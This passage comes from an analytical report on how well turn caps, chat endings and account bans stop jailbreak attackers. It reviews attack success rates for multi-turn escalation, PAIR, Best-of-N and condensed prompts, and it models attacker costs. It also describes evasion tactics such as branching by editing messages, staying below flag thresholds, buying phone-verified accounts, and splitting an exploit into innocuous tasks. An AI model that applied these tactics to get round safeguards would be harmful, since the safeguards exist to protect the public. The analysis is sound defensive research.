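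With ten separate conversations per request, the success rate rose to 92% against GPT-5.4 and 96% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Feng and colleagues estimated that the rates would reach 98% and 99% after 50 conversations, using the statistical method from their earlier work on repeated attempts. Further conversations raised this attacker's success rate by 30 to 38 percentage points, and limiting the length of each conversation would leave most of that gain intact.

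### What accumulated context adds

Li and colleagues tested the effect of context more directly by making the same requests in three ways. They asked once, repeated a refused request in the same thread with minor rephrasing, or used Foot-in-the-Door, which starts with safe, related topics and approaches the harmful request gradually. The last two methods produced conversations of similar length.

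| Target model | Asking once | Repeating after refusal | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating a request within one conversation raised the success rate by only two to six percentage points. Against GPT-4o, the rate rose from 12% to 18%, whereas three independent tries at 12% each would have reached 32%. One likely reason is that the rephrased requests were too similar to count as independent tries. Another is that the model's earlier refusals were in its context on each repeat, which may have made it more likely to refuse again. An attacker who only repeats a request may therefore do better by starting a new conversation.

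Claude's conversation-ending tool is meant for users who persist after several refusals. Of the tactics in this experiment, it is therefore best suited to stopping repetition, which gained the attacker least. Gradual escalation had a success rate 35 to 59 points higher than repetition, and it is designed to avoid refusals.

The size of that advantage is uncertain, because Foot-in-the-Door looks much weaker under strict marking. Zhang and colleagues found that its success rate against GPT-4o was 87% according to its own judge (a model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful), but 18% when three different judges had to agree. Many of the answers it obtains may be only partly useful to an attacker. Crescendo did better under the strict marking, succeeding on 67% of requests against GPT-4o and 18% against GPT-5 with the budget of ten exchanges.

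In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns fixed and changed the preparatory questions. They ordered the questions from mild to more harmful, used only mild ones, or mixed questions of different levels in random order. Against Llama-3, the rising order succeeded in 82% of cases, compared with 46% for mild questions alone and 48% for random order. Against two versions of Vicuna, an older and weaker model, the rising order and mild questions alone were equally successful, at 96% for one version and 100% for the other. Harmless conversation was enough to weaken the Vicuna models, but escalating the questions increased the success rate against better-defended models.

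Staying in a conversation also lets the attacker react to what the model writes. Li and colleagues gave three versions of an attack the same number of turns and retries. Against GPT-4o, the version that planned and revised its strategy most freely succeeded on 82% of requests, compared with 54% for a fixed script. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash, the figures were 47% and 27%. The more adaptive version also had more planning resources, so not all of the gain came from reading the replies.

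When longer conversations appear to help attackers on average, a single technique can account for most of the gain. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that authorise payments, compared single messages with longer exchanges in six categories of attack. In the category that relied on forged data, such as fake receipts, unauthorised transfers occurred in 1 of 2,184 cases with single messages and 112 of 2,183 with longer exchanges. In the other five, longer exchanges made little or no difference. The researchers warn against generalising from one field.

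#### Do safeguards weaken in long chats?

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. As an example, it said that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline to someone in distress at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

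That person was not trying to defeat the safeguards, but the admission still matters for attacks because it suggests that a conversation's length alone can weaken a model's behaviour.

The weakness has since shrunk in the cases OpenAI measures. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations about self-harm and suicide, which the company had chosen as likely to cause failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also reported that models working alone on long tasks were worse at remembering instructions, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

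A long conversation can also help the defender, because an ambiguous request means something different after a user has hinted at wanting to hurt somebody. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that training ChatGPT to use such earlier signs improved its safe responses in long single conversations by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. A strict turn cap removes some of the attacker's accumulated context along with evidence that the model or a monitor could have used.

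### What would a turn cap stop?

Suppose an attack needs m turns of preparation before the harmful request can succeed, and the provider caps each chat at L turns. Each chat then allows L − m tries, or none if m is at least L.

| Attack | Effect of a cap of L turns per chat |
|---|---|
| Repeating a request without preparation | Leaves up to L tries per chat |
| Gradual persuasion with fewer than L turns of preparation | Leaves up to L − m tries per chat |
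| Gradual persuasion with L or more turns of preparation | Stops the attack |
| Preparation packed into the same message as the request | Leaves up to L tries per chat |
| Several branches that share information | Stops only the branches that need more than L turns |
| A task split among separate chats | Stops only the parts that need more than L turns |

If an attacker needs four turns of preparation, Bing's original cap of five turns would leave one try per chat, and its later cap of 30 would leave 26. These numbers assume that a failed try doesn't spoil the preparation and that the attacker can't edit the last step, which Claude's users can do. To prevent extra tries through editing, the provider would have to count every edit as a turn.

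Most successful attacks in recent tests were short. Half of the successful conversations in Feng and colleagues' main tests took no more than two turns, and on HarmBench three quarters took no more than four. A five-turn cap would therefore have allowed at least three quarters of the HarmBench successes. The failed conversations on HarmBench lasted 7.6 turns on average and mostly ran to the ten-turn limit, so the cap would mainly have shortened attacks that failed anyway.

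The attack in *MJ* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) had only five turns per conversation and three tries per request. It still succeeded on an average of 98% of requests across four target models and three request sets.

A cap would stop more attacks on models that are harder to persuade. Feng and colleagues' attacker used an average of 2.7 turns against a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, and 6.3 against Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, an attack that became more direct in four equal steps succeeded against Llama-3 0%, 2%, 60% and 68% of the time at successive steps. Stopping after the second step would have prevented nearly all of those successes. Against the smaller Vicuna model, the same attack succeeded 98% of the time at the first step.

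Attackers could also adapt to a cap. Feng and colleagues varied how harmful an answer had to be for their attacker to count it as a success during training. With a lower threshold, the attacker learned to finish in 1.02 turns on average, and with the highest it took 2.47. Final scores ranged only from 0.919 to 0.937, so in this training setup, at least, the attacker could learn much shorter attacks with almost no loss of performance. The researchers did not train the attacker under a strict turn cap against a current, well-defended model, where shortening attacks might reduce performance more.

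### When the preparation fits into one message

A turn cap limits the number of messages, but an attacker can put a great deal into one message. *M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, which worked about as well as the original conversations and, for many models, better. So these attacks could work without the model first agreeing to a series of small steps.

An attacker who condenses a conversation loses the chance to adjust each message to the model's last reply. Such adjustments seem to have helped the adaptive attackers in Li and colleagues' experiments. Someone also has to work out the original sequence first. An attacker could do this on an open model that has no turn cap, then try the condensed version on the target service, although it might not work as well there.

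API customers can also avoid the count by writing the conversation history themselves, which lets them put a whole invented dialogue in a single request. Li and colleagues excluded such prompts from their survey, so their success rates don't measure how well this works. A provider could count the turns in the submitted history, but the customer could present the same text as one long message. A cap on total length would be harder to avoid, but it would also affect people who want help with a long contract or a large piece of software.

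Packing everything into one message gives a safety classifier the whole attempt at once, even if it checks each message separately. That removes one advantage of gradual persuasion, in which each message can look harmless. The classifier can still miss the attempt. The *M2S* experiment found that some condensed prompts also got past specialised guardrail models, and that condensing could make them more likely to do so.

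## What changes when the attacker starts a new conversation?

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier messages from the model's context but changes almost nothing else. The attacker loses any preparation in the old thread and has to spend time, and sometimes money, rebuilding it. However, Anthropic lets users edit earlier messages in a chat that Claude has ended, which creates a branch that keeps part of the preparation.

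| | New chat | Branch from an earlier message |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation in the thread | Lost | Kept up to the edited message |
| Refusals in the thread | Gone | Gone if they came after the edited message |
| The attacker's notes and best prompt | Kept | Kept |
| Answers already obtained | Kept | Kept |
| The account and its usage limits | Unchanged | Unchanged |

### When a restart helps the attacker

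An attacker whose whole attempt fits into one message loses no preparation by restarting. A restart may even raise the chance of success, because the new thread contains no refusals. Li and colleagues found that repeating a refused request in the same thread gained the attacker little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports similar behaviour in tests on election misuse, where the model generally kept refusing when a user reframed the same request over several turns. Neither experiment repeated the requests in new threads, so we don't know how much restarting would have helped.

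A new chat can also hide the attacker's goal. Trajectory Labs, which tested Fable 5.1's safeguards for Anthropic, found that the safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In one session, its testers got Fable 5.1 to write parts of an attack on Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw from 2021, by presenting them as separate, harmless-looking tasks in new conversations. A less capable model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do comparable work alone, so Fable 5.1 may have added little.

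Editing an earlier message, which creates a new branch of the conversation, can help the attacker more than starting a new chat. Suppose someone spends four turns preparing, Claude refuses the next three messages, and then it ends the chat. In a new chat, the attacker would have to repeat the four turns, and Claude might answer them differently. If the attacker edits the fifth message instead, the new branch keeps the four turns word for word and leaves out the refusals.

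Anthropic gives the attacker a similar option in one of its tests. An automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the protected model, learns when the safeguards block it, and can rewind to an earlier state to try another approach. It must complete a task in a sealed environment, such as encrypting a victim's files, and an automatic check confirms whether it did. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test. This result compares the two models and doesn't measure how much rewinding helps, but Anthropic does treat rewinding as something a realistic attacker would do.

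### The price of resent text

An API customer may save money by restarting, because each new message in a thread means paying for the model to read the whole thread again. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. A token is usually a word or part of one.

Suppose each attempt is 250 tokens long and each refusal is 100. Over ten attempts in one thread, the model reads 18,250 tokens, which costs about 15 cents. If the attacker starts a new conversation for each attempt, the model reads 2,500 tokens, which costs 2 cents.

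A restart costs more when the attack needs preparation. Suppose it needs four preparatory exchanges, each with a 250-token message and a 1,000-token answer. Having the model write those answers again costs about 23 cents. Each attempt after that costs about 5 cents, mostly because the model has to read the preparatory exchanges. But an API customer can avoid the 23 cents by saving the old thread and sending it with the next request. In a chat app with a free or fixed-price plan, a restart mainly takes time and uses some of the user's message allowance.

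### Automated searches that restart every time

Well-known automated attacks have used new conversations for years. In Best-of-N sampling, software makes random changes to the text of a harmful request, sends each version separately, and stops when one gets a harmful answer. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 159 requests from HarmBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text, to 41% after 100 altered versions and to 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o reached about 50% after 100 versions, at a cost of $9, and 89% after 10,000.

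The researchers counted an answer as a success if it contained relevant information, even if it was incomplete, so some of these answers would have been more useful to an attacker than others. They checked the flagged answers by hand.

Repeating a request in new conversations helped the attacker even when the text stayed the same. After 500 tries, 68% of the altered requests had succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.5 times the rate for unaltered ones. This implies that about 19% of the unaltered requests succeeded, up from 0.6% on a single try. The same calculation gives only about 2.5% for GPT-4o, so how much plain repetition helps depends heavily on the model.

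If every request had the same chance of success, a rate of 41% after 100 attempts would mean a chance of about 0.5% per attempt, and nearly every request would succeed long before the 10,000th. The measured rate of 78% is lower because some requests are much harder than others. Hughes and colleagues described the growth with a power law,

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts reduce −log(ASR) by nearly half. The curve passes through about 62% at 1,000 attempts. When the researchers fitted such curves to the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

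*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law. It also finds that resending the same altered prompt can be more efficient than always making a new one, contrary to the original experiments. The dispute affects how far a provider can extrapolate from a small test, but the success rate rises with more attempts either way.

An attacker's best prompt so far is worth saving, though it may not work every time. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer about 20% of the time, so an attacker would need about five more tries on average for another success. Starting a new conversation doesn't reduce this advantage, because the researchers had found the prompt using separate requests.

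#### An attacker that remembers and a target that does not

In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), one language model attacks another. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a third model judges the answer. If the attempt failed, the attacking model reads the prompt, answer and verdict before it writes the next prompt. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) let the attacker keep this full history but gave the target each prompt "without context or history", so every attempt was a new conversation for the target.

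For each request, PAIR ran 30 such searches side by side, each with at most three steps, for a maximum of 90 queries. Chao and colleagues reported the average number of queries in the successful cases, which understates the effort per success because the attacker also sends 90 queries for every request that fails. The last column of the table includes these failures.

| Target model | Requests jailbroken | Queries, successful cases only | Queries per success, including failures |
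|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 24 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 24 | 121 |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 56 | about 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 14 | about 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |

These success rates don't prove that the attacker learned much from its notes. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 90 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success about 60% of the time. *LIAR* (2024), which proposes a rival attack, tested PAIR against GPT-3.5 and attributes most of PAIR's success to the variety of first prompts, with refinement adding less. Chao and colleagues themselves recommend many short searches over a few long ones. If attacks succeed mainly because of fresh starts, forcing the attacker into a new conversation is a weak defence.

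An attacker can also reuse a successful prompt on a different model. Of the prompts that PAIR found to jailbreak GPT-4, 65% also worked on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini Pro, but no more than 2% worked on either Claude model.

### What has changed since

Newer models resist these older attacks much better. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the red-team study of Fable 5 mentioned earlier, drew on 7,826 harmful requests. PAIR succeeded on 7.7% of the requests it tried against Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7% against Fable 5, in a run that a software fault cut short. A related attack that explores a tree of prompts succeeded on between 5.0% and 8.8%, depending on the model. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts. This suggests that Best-of-N sampling, which also relies on disguising the text, may work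 poorly too, but Franco tried only six disguises per request, so we can't tell from this result how well thousands of random variations would work.

The fall from PAIR's 48% against GPT-4 is partly due to stricter judging. Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judges agreed. For PAIR against Opus 4.8, the judges confirmed only 15.5% of the answers that the attack's own scorer had flagged, so the scorer had declared success on roughly half of the requests. Because the search stopped whenever the scorer declared success, it may have ended too early on many requests. A human attacker who read the answers could have continued. The tests also left out the separate classifiers and monitoring of a live service, which would make attacks harder.

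Attackers have improved as well. The successor to SEMA described earlier had much higher success rates against other recent models. PAIR's low scores in 2026 therefore show that models now resist an attack from 2023, but they are little evidence of how well models resist the best current attacks.

Separate classifiers have made some searches far longer, though still cheap. Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute needed about 660,000 queries and $330 to defeat the classifiers that Anthropic uses against biological misuse. They needed about 800,000 queries and $210 to defeat the classifier that screens inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5. The prompts they found also worked on questions not used in the search, so an attacker could spread the cost over many questions.

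The prices do not include the months of research behind the attack. The accounts were also exempt from bans, while ordinary accounts would probably have been banned after repeated flags. A limit on chat length would not have hindered the search, which does not need a continuing conversation.

### Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports how many attempts outside testers made to jailbreak it, but gives no success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours and got no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. If the attempts had been independent and equally difficult, no successes in 6,700 would put the chance of success per attempt below about 0.045%, with 95% confidence. That figure is only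 a rough guide because real prompts vary so much. The testers also looked only at cybersecurity.

A public contest in 2025 tested an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. According to Davies and colleagues, participants held more than 300,000 chats in seven days. Four participants extracted harmful answers to the eight target questions, and only one found a fully universal jailbreak.

Developers publish much clearer figures for prompt injection, a different kind of attack in which an outsider hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for an honest user. The outsider usually doesn't control the conversation, so ending it would not force them to start a new one, as it might force a jailbreaker. These figures can't serve as jailbreak rates, but they show how the chance of at least one success grows over repeated attempts.

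| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% after 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | – | 78.6% after 200 |

The figures for the first three models come from a single test in the system card. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which come from other tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate is close to this prediction at 10 attempts but far below it at 100, probably because the remaining cases were the hard ones.

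Another prompt-injection test in the system card shows that repeated attempts can defeat a good safeguard. An automated attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Adding monitors that inspect incoming material cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the monitors. With a weaker attacker, the same monitors cut the share of successful attempts from 9% to 2%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 31 to 18. Lowering the chance of success per attempt always increases the average number of attempts an attacker needs, but it prevents success only if the attacker runs out of attempts first.

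### The expected cost of a success

The cost of a restart can be compared directly with the benefit of a better safeguard. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, c the cost of an attempt, r the cost of a restart, and k the number of attempts allowed per conversation. An attacker who keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average and has to restart after every k of them, which adds r/k to the cost of each attempt. The expected cost of a success is therefore about

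(1/p)(c + r/k).

If p = 1%, c = $0.01, r = $0.02 and k = 5, a success costs an average of 100 × $0.01 = $1.00 without a limit and 100 × ($0.01 + $0.004) = $1.40 with one. The formula is approximate because the last conversation usually ends before its fifth attempt, but the error here is about a cent.

Halving p to 0.5% doubles the cost, whatever the values of c, r and k.

| Attempts allowed per conversation | Cost at p = 1% | Cost at p = 0.5% |
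|---|---|---|
| No limit | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 10 | $1.20 | $2.40 |
| 5 | $1.40 | $2.80 |
| 2 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| 1 | $3.00 | $6.00 |

To match the effect of halving p, the provider would have to end every conversation after two attempts. It can't tell in advance which messages are attempts, so a fixed cap would also limit honest users to two messages per conversation.

The limit multiplies the attacker's cost by 1 + r/(kc), so it works best when a restart is expensive compared with an attempt. With the token prices worked out above, rebuilding four exchanges costs about 23 cents and each attempt about 5 cents. A limit of five attempts per conversation would roughly double the cost of a success, from about $4.60 to $9.20 at p = 1%. If the attacker can branch from an earlier message or resend a saved thread, r falls to almost nothing and the limit has almost no effect.

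For someone typing by hand, time matters more than tokens. Suppose that each of m preparatory turns takes as long as an attempt, so that r = mc, and that the provider caps chats at L turns. This leaves k = L − m attempts, and the cap multiplies the attacker's cost by

L / (L − m).

With four turns of preparation, Bing's original five-turn cap would multiply the number of turns needed for a success by five, but its later 30-turn cap would add only 15%. If the attack needs no preparation, m is zero and the cap adds only the moment it takes to open a new chat.

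The calculation has to include every resource the attacker uses. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two attacks with the same number of answers can need very different amounts of computing, for example because one also runs an attacking model and a judge. Running these extra models raises c, so the resources needed for a restart matter relatively less.

Here too, p must be the value for the particular request. If one request has a 1.9% chance of success per attempt and another has a 0.1% chance, the average is 1%, but at one cent per attempt the first costs about $0.53 and the second $10.00. An attacker who needs one particular answer may have to pay the higher price. Feng and colleagues also consider an attacker who picks a new harmful request at random for each attempt. The average does apply to that attacker, who pays $1.00 for a success on any request, because they don't keep returning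 to the hard one.

Large automated searches run through an API, where a fresh request costs no more than a continued one. If restarting did carry a charge, it would in principle raise costs most, proportionally, for the cheapest searches. Davies and colleagues paid about a twentieth of a cent per query against Anthropic's classifiers, or $330 in total. A two-cent restart charge every five queries would have raised that to about $2,970.

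## Do account bans stop an attacker who can open more accounts?

A ban hinders an attacker more than ending a chat does, because it closes all the account's conversations at once and forces the attacker to get another account. This can make a long automated search for a jailbreak many times more expensive. A ban matters less to someone who needs only a few attempts, and a well-funded organisation can buy thousands of accounts.

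### From a blocked request to a ban

Providers don't ban an account every time a classifier blocks a request, partly because many blocked requests are harmless. According to *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its Usage Policy, and may ban them for repeated violations. For API customers, it ties warnings to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" across the whole account, so spreading attempts over many conversations doesn't lower the count.

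*Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older Anthropic description of the process, describes rules and thresholds that trigger automatic action, while human reviewers decide borderline cases. Anthropic gives no numbers for the thresholds, and an attacker who knew them could stop just short of them.

OpenAI may similarly warn a user for trying to bypass its safeguards, suspend the account temporarily, or close it permanently, particularly if violations continue after a warning. It considers the severity of a violation and the user's past violations, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. ChatGPT users typically get a warning or a blocked answer, with bans for egregious behaviour in "a very limited set of circumstances", according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Someone who makes a few failed attempts may therefore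 keep the account.

| Response | What it costs the attacker |
|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing directly, and it reveals that the provider has noticed |
| Throttle | Time, unless the attacker adds accounts |
| Temporary suspension | A wait or another account |
| Ban | Another account |

Anthropic also forbids a banned person from opening a new account or using an existing one, and forbids other users from giving that person access. Nobody may create several accounts to avoid detection, or automate account creation. These rules let Anthropic close a replacement account without waiting for new violations, but only if it recognises who is using the account.

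In the most serious cases, a provider may refer an attacker to law enforcement, and opening a new account doesn't undo that. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says it will notify law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. We don't know how many involved a jailbreak.

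### Does an ended chat count against the account?

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. Constantin reports that after several such endings, the user may temporarily lose access to the whole account. The rule does not cover jailbreaks in general, so a person who wants help with malicious software might never trigger it.

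Anthropic has announced nothing comparable for Claude, and when Claude ends a chat, the account's other conversations stay open. The company may still count the messages that led Claude to end the chat, because those can break the Usage Policy whether or not Claude ends it.

A service can turn a conversation limit into an account limit by counting the chats it ends on each account. Suppose it ends each chat after five attempts and pauses the account for the rest of the day after three ended chats. An attacker then gets 15 attempts a day per account, which at a 1% chance per attempt gives about a 14% chance of at least one success that day. Without the pause, the attacker could keep opening new chats all day.

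### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table also uses earlier Anthropic reports (2025, 2026) and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
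| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These figures include bans for reasons other than jailbreaking, such as breaking Anthropic's terms of service or using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, so the figures don't show how many bans were for jailbreaking. The increase could be due to more users, better detection, a campaign against fraudulent accounts or a combination of these.

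The figures also count accounts, not people. Someone who replaces a banned account 100 times adds 101 bans to the total if Anthropic catches every account. A high number of bans can therefore mean that Anthropic finds many offenders, that the same offenders keep coming back, or both.

The appeals don't give a false-positive rate either, because many people whose accounts Anthropic closed by mistake may never have appealed. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 0.4% of the number it imposed in the same period. If every banned user had appealed and won as often as those who did, it would have overturned about 1.2 million, but that figure is probably far too high because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. Appeals succeeded about three times as often as in the previous half-year, which suggests that mistakes may have become more common as bans increased.

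### What bans add to the cost of a success

The formula (1/p)(c + r/k) gives the expected cost of a success when the attacker pays only for attempts and restarts. Bans add the cost of accounts. Let a be the price of a replacement account, f the share of attempts that the provider flags, and b the number of flags that lead to a ban. An average attempt uses up f/b of an account, so the expected cost of a success becomes

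(1/p)(c + r/k + af/b).

Davies and colleagues ran a search against Anthropic's classifiers that took 660,000 queries and cost $330, using accounts that were exempt from bans. If someone ran the same search on ordinary accounts, and Anthropic flagged half the queries and banned each account after 20 flags, the search would produce 330,000 flags and use up 16,500 accounts. If each new account cost $1, the accounts would cost $16,500, fifty times as much as the queries.

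The share of queries flagged, the number of flags before a ban and the price of an account are all assumptions. Half is a plausible share for this attack, which needs both blocked and allowed requests to guide it. The number of flags is a guess, and the table shows how much the result depends on it and on the account price.

| Price of an account | Ban after 5 flags | Ban after 20 flags | Ban after 100 flags |
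|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $6,600 | $1,650 | $330 |
| $1 | $66,000 | $16,500 | $3,300 |
| $5 | $330,000 | $82,500 | $16,500 |

Even the cheapest case doubles the original bill, though an attacker could still spread the cost over many harmful questions.

#### Slow bans and small attacks

The calculation assumes the ban takes effect at the 20th flag. If the ban comes a day later, an account sending 1,000 queries an hour sends 24,000 more queries and collects another 12,000 flags. The attacker then needs only 28 accounts for the whole search, costing $28. A provider that wants to stop automated searches therefore has to suspend accounts quickly, or at least throttle them while somebody reviews the flags.

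Bans also do much less against an attack that needs few attempts. In the earlier example, with a 1% chance of success per attempt and five attempts per conversation, bans raise the average cost of a success from $1.40 to $3.90 under the same assumptions about flags and account prices. About a third of such attackers would succeed before losing their first account, which they may already have had for ordinary use.

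#### Honest users who trigger flags

If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, a biologist who sends 50 a day will collect about 20 flags in 40 days. A provider that banned users for their total number of flags would eventually ban many of its most active users in sensitive fields. Counting flags over a limited period, or as a share of each user's requests, would work better.

A patient attacker can avoid bans by staying below the flag limit. If the provider bans an account for 20 flags in a week, an attacker who stays at 19 can send about 38 queries a week from each account, assuming half are flagged. A search of 660,000 queries would then take 1,000 accounts about 17 weeks. The accounts would cost only $1,000, but the provider would have four months to notice the pattern or change its classifiers.

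### What does a replacement account cost?

Many online services text a code to new users to check that they have a phone. Vendors sell temporary access to phone numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced an index of the vendors' daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge summarised the data for the year to July 2025 in *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

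| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Phone numbers cost more in Japan and Australia because SIM cards are more expensive there and rules require photo identification. An attacker can buy a number from a cheaper country instead, unless the service rejects it. Supply is unlikely to limit attackers, as vendors keep millions of verifications available for the United States and the United Kingdom. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

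A working account can cost more than the listed price. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. At 21%, each working account takes almost five tries. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Many platforms block virtual numbers, which often carry data that identifies the company behind them, but a number on a physical SIM card is hard to tell from an ordinary customer's.

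Some sellers offer ready-made accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language shop that sells Gmail accounts from about $1.37. It is therefore reasonable to assume a price of $1 for an account that requires only an email address and a phone number. This estimate comes from other kinds of online service, and an account with an AI company may cost more.

Law enforcement can disrupt this market, but sellers adapt. In April 2025 the United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards for this purpose. After Russia banned the registration of accounts for third parties, vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers but kept selling verifications with numbers from other countries.

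### Campaigns that used thousands of accounts

The best evidence that organisations can keep replacing accounts comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is often legitimate, but Anthropic forbids outsiders from distilling Claude without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

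| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |

The developers reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to AI models that a customer can't get directly. According to Anthropic, these services replace each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, more than the 16,500 that the whole search in the calculation above would require. It also mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made them harder to detect.

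A jailbreak search run through the same network would probably lose accounts much faster than distillation does. Distillation requests often look harmless one at a time, so a classifier has much less to flag. The distillation accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, whereas in the calculation a jailbreaker loses an account after about 40 queries. The network's owner also might not want to risk accounts that serve other customers.

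Bans didn't end these campaigns quickly, but Anthropic did find them. It noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

OpenAI has had similar trouble. It told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The report also says that more of the groups OpenAI disrupts seem to use several AI models.

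An attacker who can use several services has less reason to pay for a new account with the one that banned them. If another company's model is good enough for the task and easier to jailbreak, the attacker won't pay more for a new account than it would cost to use that model. A company's bans therefore give the most protection when its model can do something that others can't.

### Bans as lost time

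Bans cost an attacker money and also slow them down. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could include this delay in an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The one in the paper is for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

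In one example, the developer requires proof of identity, for instance through the US government's login service, to make it hard for banned users to open new accounts. The developer first suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests. If they continue, it warns them and then bans them. In serious enough cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities.

The developer tests the safeguards with a red team, a group of people whom it pays to get past them. Banning these testers for real would waste their time and make the results erratic, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately:

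1. In the main test, the testers keep their accounts. When they would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds a penalty to the time they have spent.
2. A second red team looks for ways around the identity checks, to find out how long a banned person would need to get back in. That delay determines the penalty in the main test.
3. Experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

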